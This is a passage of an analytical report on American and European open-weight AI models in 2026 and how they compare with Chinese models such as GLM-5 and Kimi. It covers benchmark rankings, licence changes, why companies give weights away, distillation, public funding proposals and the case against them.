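In February 2026 the best American open-weight model was probably gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had released the previous August under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It has 117 billion parameters, less than a sixth of GLM-5's total, and runs on a single H100 chip. Even at its launch, Artificial Analysis ranked it behind DeepSeek's R1 and one of Alibaba's Qwen models (quoted in Willison, 2025). On the version of Artificial Analysis's index that scored GLM-5 at 50, gpt-oss-120b scored 33.

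The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, released Olmo 3 in November 2025. Its largest version has only 32 billion parameters, but the institute publishes the full training data, the training process and intermediate versions of the model, as Willison notes. Researchers can use these to study how training shaped the model, which they cannot do with GLM-5. Arcee, a San Francisco start-up, released Trinity Large on 27 January, according to *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026). Meta's last open release, Llama 4, was ten months old.

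Europe's main open-weight model was Mistral Large 3, which the French company Mistral released in December 2025 under Apache 2.0. At 675 billion parameters, it was almost as large as GLM-5, but it did not perform as well. On 30 April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) listed only Chinese models in its open-weight top ten. The two best non-Chinese models were Google's Gemma 4 31B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. Mistral Large 3 therefore ranked below Gemma 4 31B, which has less than a twentieth as many parameters.

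That ranking also casts doubt on Arcee's description of Trinity-Large-Thinking, the 399-billion-parameter reasoning version of its model that it released in the spring. Data Phoenix reports that the company called it "the strongest open model ever released outside of China", apparently based on benchmark results that Arcee itself published.

### What American companies released in 2026

Artificial Analysis changed its index during the year, so the table sets each American model beside a GLM model on the same version.

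| Model | Weights released | Total parameters | Index version | Score | GLM model on that version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 117 billion | v4.0 | 33 | GLM-5: 50 |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3 Super | March 2026 | 120 billion | v4.0 | 36 | GLM-5: 50 |
| Google Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 31 billion | v4.0 | 39 | GLM-5: 50 |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 550 billion | v4.0 | 48 | GLM-5: 50 |
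| Thinking Machines Inkling | July 2026 | 975 billion | v4.1 | 41 | GLM-5.2: 51 |
| Meta Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | 30 billion | v4.1.1 | 35 | GLM-5.2: 53 |
| Meta Muse Spark 1.2 | October 2026 | 816 billion | v4.1.1 | 57 | GLM-5.3: 60 |

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, released almost four months after GLM-5, was the first American open-weight model to come near it in performance. By then the best Chinese open model, Kimi K2.6, had 54 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026). Nvidia's model ranked first only among American open-weight models, not among all open-weight models as The AI Bench (2026) wrote.

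Inkling came from Thinking Machines, a company founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief. It scored 10 points lower than GLM-5.2, but Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) reports that it used an average of 25,000 output tokens per task, compared with 43,000 for GLM-5.2. At list prices, Inkling's output costs about 12 cents per task and GLM-5.2's about 19 cents, although Inkling costs slightly more per token.

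Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model activates 42 billion parameters per token and can run on Apple's Mac Studio desktops. The desktop version is presumably compressed, since the model's 816 billion parameters take up about 408 gigabytes even at four bits each. The score of 57 is for the hosted Muse Spark 1.2, whose weights Meta had promised in August. The open model had extra safety training, so it may score slightly differently.

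On the day of Meta's release, Artificial Analysis named Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL the leading American open-weight model. It had presumably not yet ranked Meta's model. By early December, Amazon's Ergo led the American open models in Sebastian Raschka's comparison, but it was still well behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The New York start-up Reflection AI aimed most directly at Z.ai. Its first model, Beam, has 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*. Reflection said on 5 October that Beam matched GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning with a third to a quarter of the inference computing, and promised the weights later that month. Its pre-training was fairly small:

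6 × 23 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about half the figure for GLM-5. Reflection used more computing time for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. Reinforcement learning took four weeks on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, while pre-training took under four weeks on 6,144.

Beam did poorly in independent testing. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, gives it about 18 points on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 46.5 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and about 31 for Inkling 2 Small, a newer model from Thinking Machines. Version 5 is the first in which private tests make up most of the index, and Reflection's own results may have depended more on public tests.

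### Did Western licences loosen as Chinese ones tightened?

In September, Brand and Lambert correctly reported that Google and Meta had switched to Apache 2.0 while the leading Chinese companies added conditions. Google had released earlier Gemma models under its own terms, which prohibited certain uses. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) confirms that Glimmer was Meta's first open model under Apache 2.0 and that every earlier one came with a Llama licence. The Llama licences required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, a condition similar to the one Z.ai put on GLM-5.3.

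But the comparison is between small Western models and large Chinese ones. Gemma 4 31B and Muse Glimmer each have about 4 per cent as many parameters as GLM-5. The Chinese companies added conditions to their flagship models, but Z.ai kept the MIT licence for GLM-5.3-Flash, which is far larger than either American model. The headline of Chen (2026), *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, suggests that Meta released its own large model less freely than Glimmer.

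Some smaller American developers released large models on permissive terms. Arcee used Apache 2.0 for Trinity-Large-Thinking, as did the coding-model company Poolside for its flagship, Laguna-M.1. Interconnects reported that Poolside also announced that "open weights are now our default". Nvidia's licence for Nemotron 3 Ultra covers the training data and recipes as well as the weights, making the model much more open than GLM-5.

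### Who gains from giving a model away?

A company that sells access to a model has to recover the cost of training it from the margin on each token. Suppose training cost $1 billion, and the company charges $10 per million tokens that cost it $4 to produce. It would break even after selling about 167 trillion tokens. If it publishes the weights, other hosts can sell the same model without paying for its training. If they push the price down to $5, the company will have to sell 1,000 trillion tokens to break even.

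On GLM-5's launch day, the American host DeepInfra charged $0.80 per million input tokens and $2.56 per million output tokens, a fifth less than Z.ai charged, according to Artificial Analysis' launch report, *GLM-5*.

Anthropic and OpenAI have the most to lose from open models, because they earn most of their revenue from subscriptions and API sales. SemiAnalysis thinks it would be "disastrous" for the margins of such companies if open models caught up with closed ones. Anthropic has never released the weights of a Claude model. It gives safety reasons for this, but it also has a commercial motive, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much each matters. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b but kept its best models closed. In July, gpt-oss-120b was still the OpenAI model in Artificial Analysis' comparison of American open-weight models.

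Nvidia, by contrast, can earn money from giving Nemotron away, because companies that download the model need chips to run it. Nvidia trained it in NVFP4, a four-bit number format that its recent chips handle directly. Its rival AMD trained a small open model on AMD chips and published every stage of the process, which is useful advertising for hardware that few developers train on. Cloud companies also earn money whichever model a customer runs, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered Muse Spark Open on the day it came out.

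A start-up has no existing sales to protect, and free weights can attract customers for its paid products. Thinking Machines charges for Tinker, a service for customising models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company was concentrating on customisation rather than on beating OpenAI and Anthropic in benchmarks. According to TBPN Digest (2025), Reflection planned to sell evaluation, customisation and tools for building agents because its chief executive, Misha Laskin, thought few companies would adopt a raw model without such help.

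Meta and Google can fund their models with advertising revenue, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Meta Sparks A Price War*, but they still hold back their best work. Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed for security and performance reasons, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). It had also replaced Muse Spark 1.2 with version 1.3 by early September, six weeks before it published the older model's weights, and giving away a model costs less once customers have begun moving to its successor.

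### Building on Chinese models

Some Western developers responded by building on Chinese models. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China, and Microsoft published its own version two months later. Anysphere built Cursor's Composer 2 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so it avoided the cost of pre-training and could spend its money on improving the model's programming.

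Thinking Machines pre-trained Inkling itself on 45 trillion tokens, but used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the later training data, The Decoder reports. This is distillation of a Chinese model by an American company. Unlike the campaigns that Anthropic describes, this distillation was disclosed by the company, and it needed no false accounts because Moonshot had published the model's weights.

The approach is cheap and gives good results quickly, but it leaves the developer dependent on the next Chinese release. VentureBeat noted that Chinese companies had begun moving back towards closed models just as Cursor and Nvidia were releasing variants of Chinese models. The House chairmen's proposal to exclude Chinese-developed models from federal contracts could also cover products like Composer 2. It is harder to say whether the exclusion should apply to Inkling, which contains no Chinese weights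 but was trained partly on the outputs of Chinese models.

### Proposals for public support

The best-known campaign for American open models is the ATOM Project (for "American Truly Open Models"). Nathan Lambert, then at the Allen Institute, launched it in a personal capacity in August 2025. He first called it the "American DeepSeek Project", as he explains in Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*. The ATOM Project argues that American researchers need leading open models made in the United States. It recommends having several laboratories that each train open models with more than 10,000 advanced chips, so that the country would not depend on one company's strategy. Meta's changes of course have since shown that such dependence is a real risk.

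Lambert called the shortage of such models largely "a coordination problem", according to Slashdot, which lists a research director at Nvidia and OpenAI's chief strategy officer among his supporters. The cost is large for a university but modest for the industry. At $3 per chip per hour, the computing for one laboratory would cost:

10,000 × $3 × 8,760 hours ≈ $263 million a year

Reflection has agreed to rent chips from SpaceX in a deal worth $6.3 billion. According to FutureSearch, this costs Reflection about $1.8 billion a year, enough to pay for almost seven such laboratories.

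Public funding has been much smaller. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation committed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to the Allen Institute's work on open models for science. The federal government can also support developers by buying their models. In May 2026 Reflection agreed to supply models to the Energy Department and the Pentagon, according to *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (2026).

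In Europe, OpenEuroLLM, a group of universities, companies and computing centres, began work in 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, partly from the European Union. Swiss public institutions released Apertus that September, with open data as well as open weights, and have since trained it on 2 trillion more tokens. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, all active, and was first trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, that took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly as many as GLM-5's pre-training. Yet Apertus has never been close to the leading open models, so paying for computing time is evidently not enough. Its developers left out data from websites that had opted out and did far less of the later training that made GLM-5 useful as an agent.

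The industry open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, asks policymakers to widen access to computing for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It also defends distillation as a normal technique. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Reflection and Arcee signed early, and OpenAI, Google and Amazon joined later. DoorDash also signed, although the House committees were questioning it about Chinese models at the time. Anthropic is not among the signatories.

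In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee put "Build the American Alternative" first among their groups of recommendations. Their complaint that the United States has no competitive open-weight model is fair for the largest models, where Kimi K3.1 Pro was clearly ahead of any American open-weight model. It is less convincing for the small models that many businesses run. Muse Glimmer scored 35, compared with 38 for Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3.6 27B. However, Glimmer was weaker at office tasks and far more often gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

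### The case against

Cost is the most practical objection. Reflection signed computing deals worth $7.3 billion in the summer, and its first model was far behind the leading Chinese model. A government that paid for a similar effort would risk its money competing with companies that release a new flagship every few months. FutureSearch cites reports that Nvidia was in advanced talks to buy Reflection. A purchase would leave fewer independent developers for governments to support.

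Others object that an American open model as capable as GLM-5.3 would help criminals just as much. The House committees warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from published weights for a few thousand dollars in computing, which is equally true of American weights. The signatories of the July letter concede that open weights carry risks, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

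That reply works best for abilities that attackers already have. Once GLM-5.3 is public, an equally capable American model adds little to the danger and gives defenders another choice. The reply is much weaker for a model that goes beyond anything already published. An American developer that cares about misuse would therefore hold back its most dangerous models and stay behind any Chinese company that did not.

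A third view is that closed American models already serve most customers well enough. Closed models were about four months ahead of open ones on average in early 2026, and businesses have mostly chosen to pay for them. This leaves out customers who cannot send their data to an outside company, or who need to retrain a model on their own records, as Airbnb did with Qwen. But many of them could manage with a small model, so a public programme might help them more by improving 30-billion-parameter models than by trying to match Kimi with one a hundred times larger.

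### Did Chinese models prompt all this?

Meta is the clearest example of a developer citing Chinese competition as a reason to release open models. In an August essay, Mark Zuckerberg presented open models as critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot and urged Washington to support American efforts, according to Fortune (2026). He also argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, a position that suited Meta in its competition with OpenAI and Anthropic. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* gives commercial reasons, including the rising cost of inference and companies' wish to control their own models.

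GLM-5 alone did not persuade Meta to keep releasing open weights. Two months after GLM-5 came out, Meta launched Muse Spark, which Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) describes as the company's first model without open weights. Meta moved back toward open weights only after GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out.

Most of the other plans predate GLM-5. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b six months before it. Reflection raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build an "American DeepSeek", and Nvidia announced Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra that December. On 5 January, Brand and Lambert (2026) wrote in *Latest open artifacts (#17)* of "renewed motivation" in the United States and of much stronger open models from Nvidia and Arcee.

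Much of that motivation came from DeepSeek and Qwen, as the names of the American projects suggest. Z.ai's models served more as a point of comparison. Arcee compared Trinity-Large-Thinking with GLM-5, and Reflection compared Beam with GLM-5.2, both after work on their own models was well under way. Without GLM-5, these companies would probably have released much the same models and compared them with Kimi instead.
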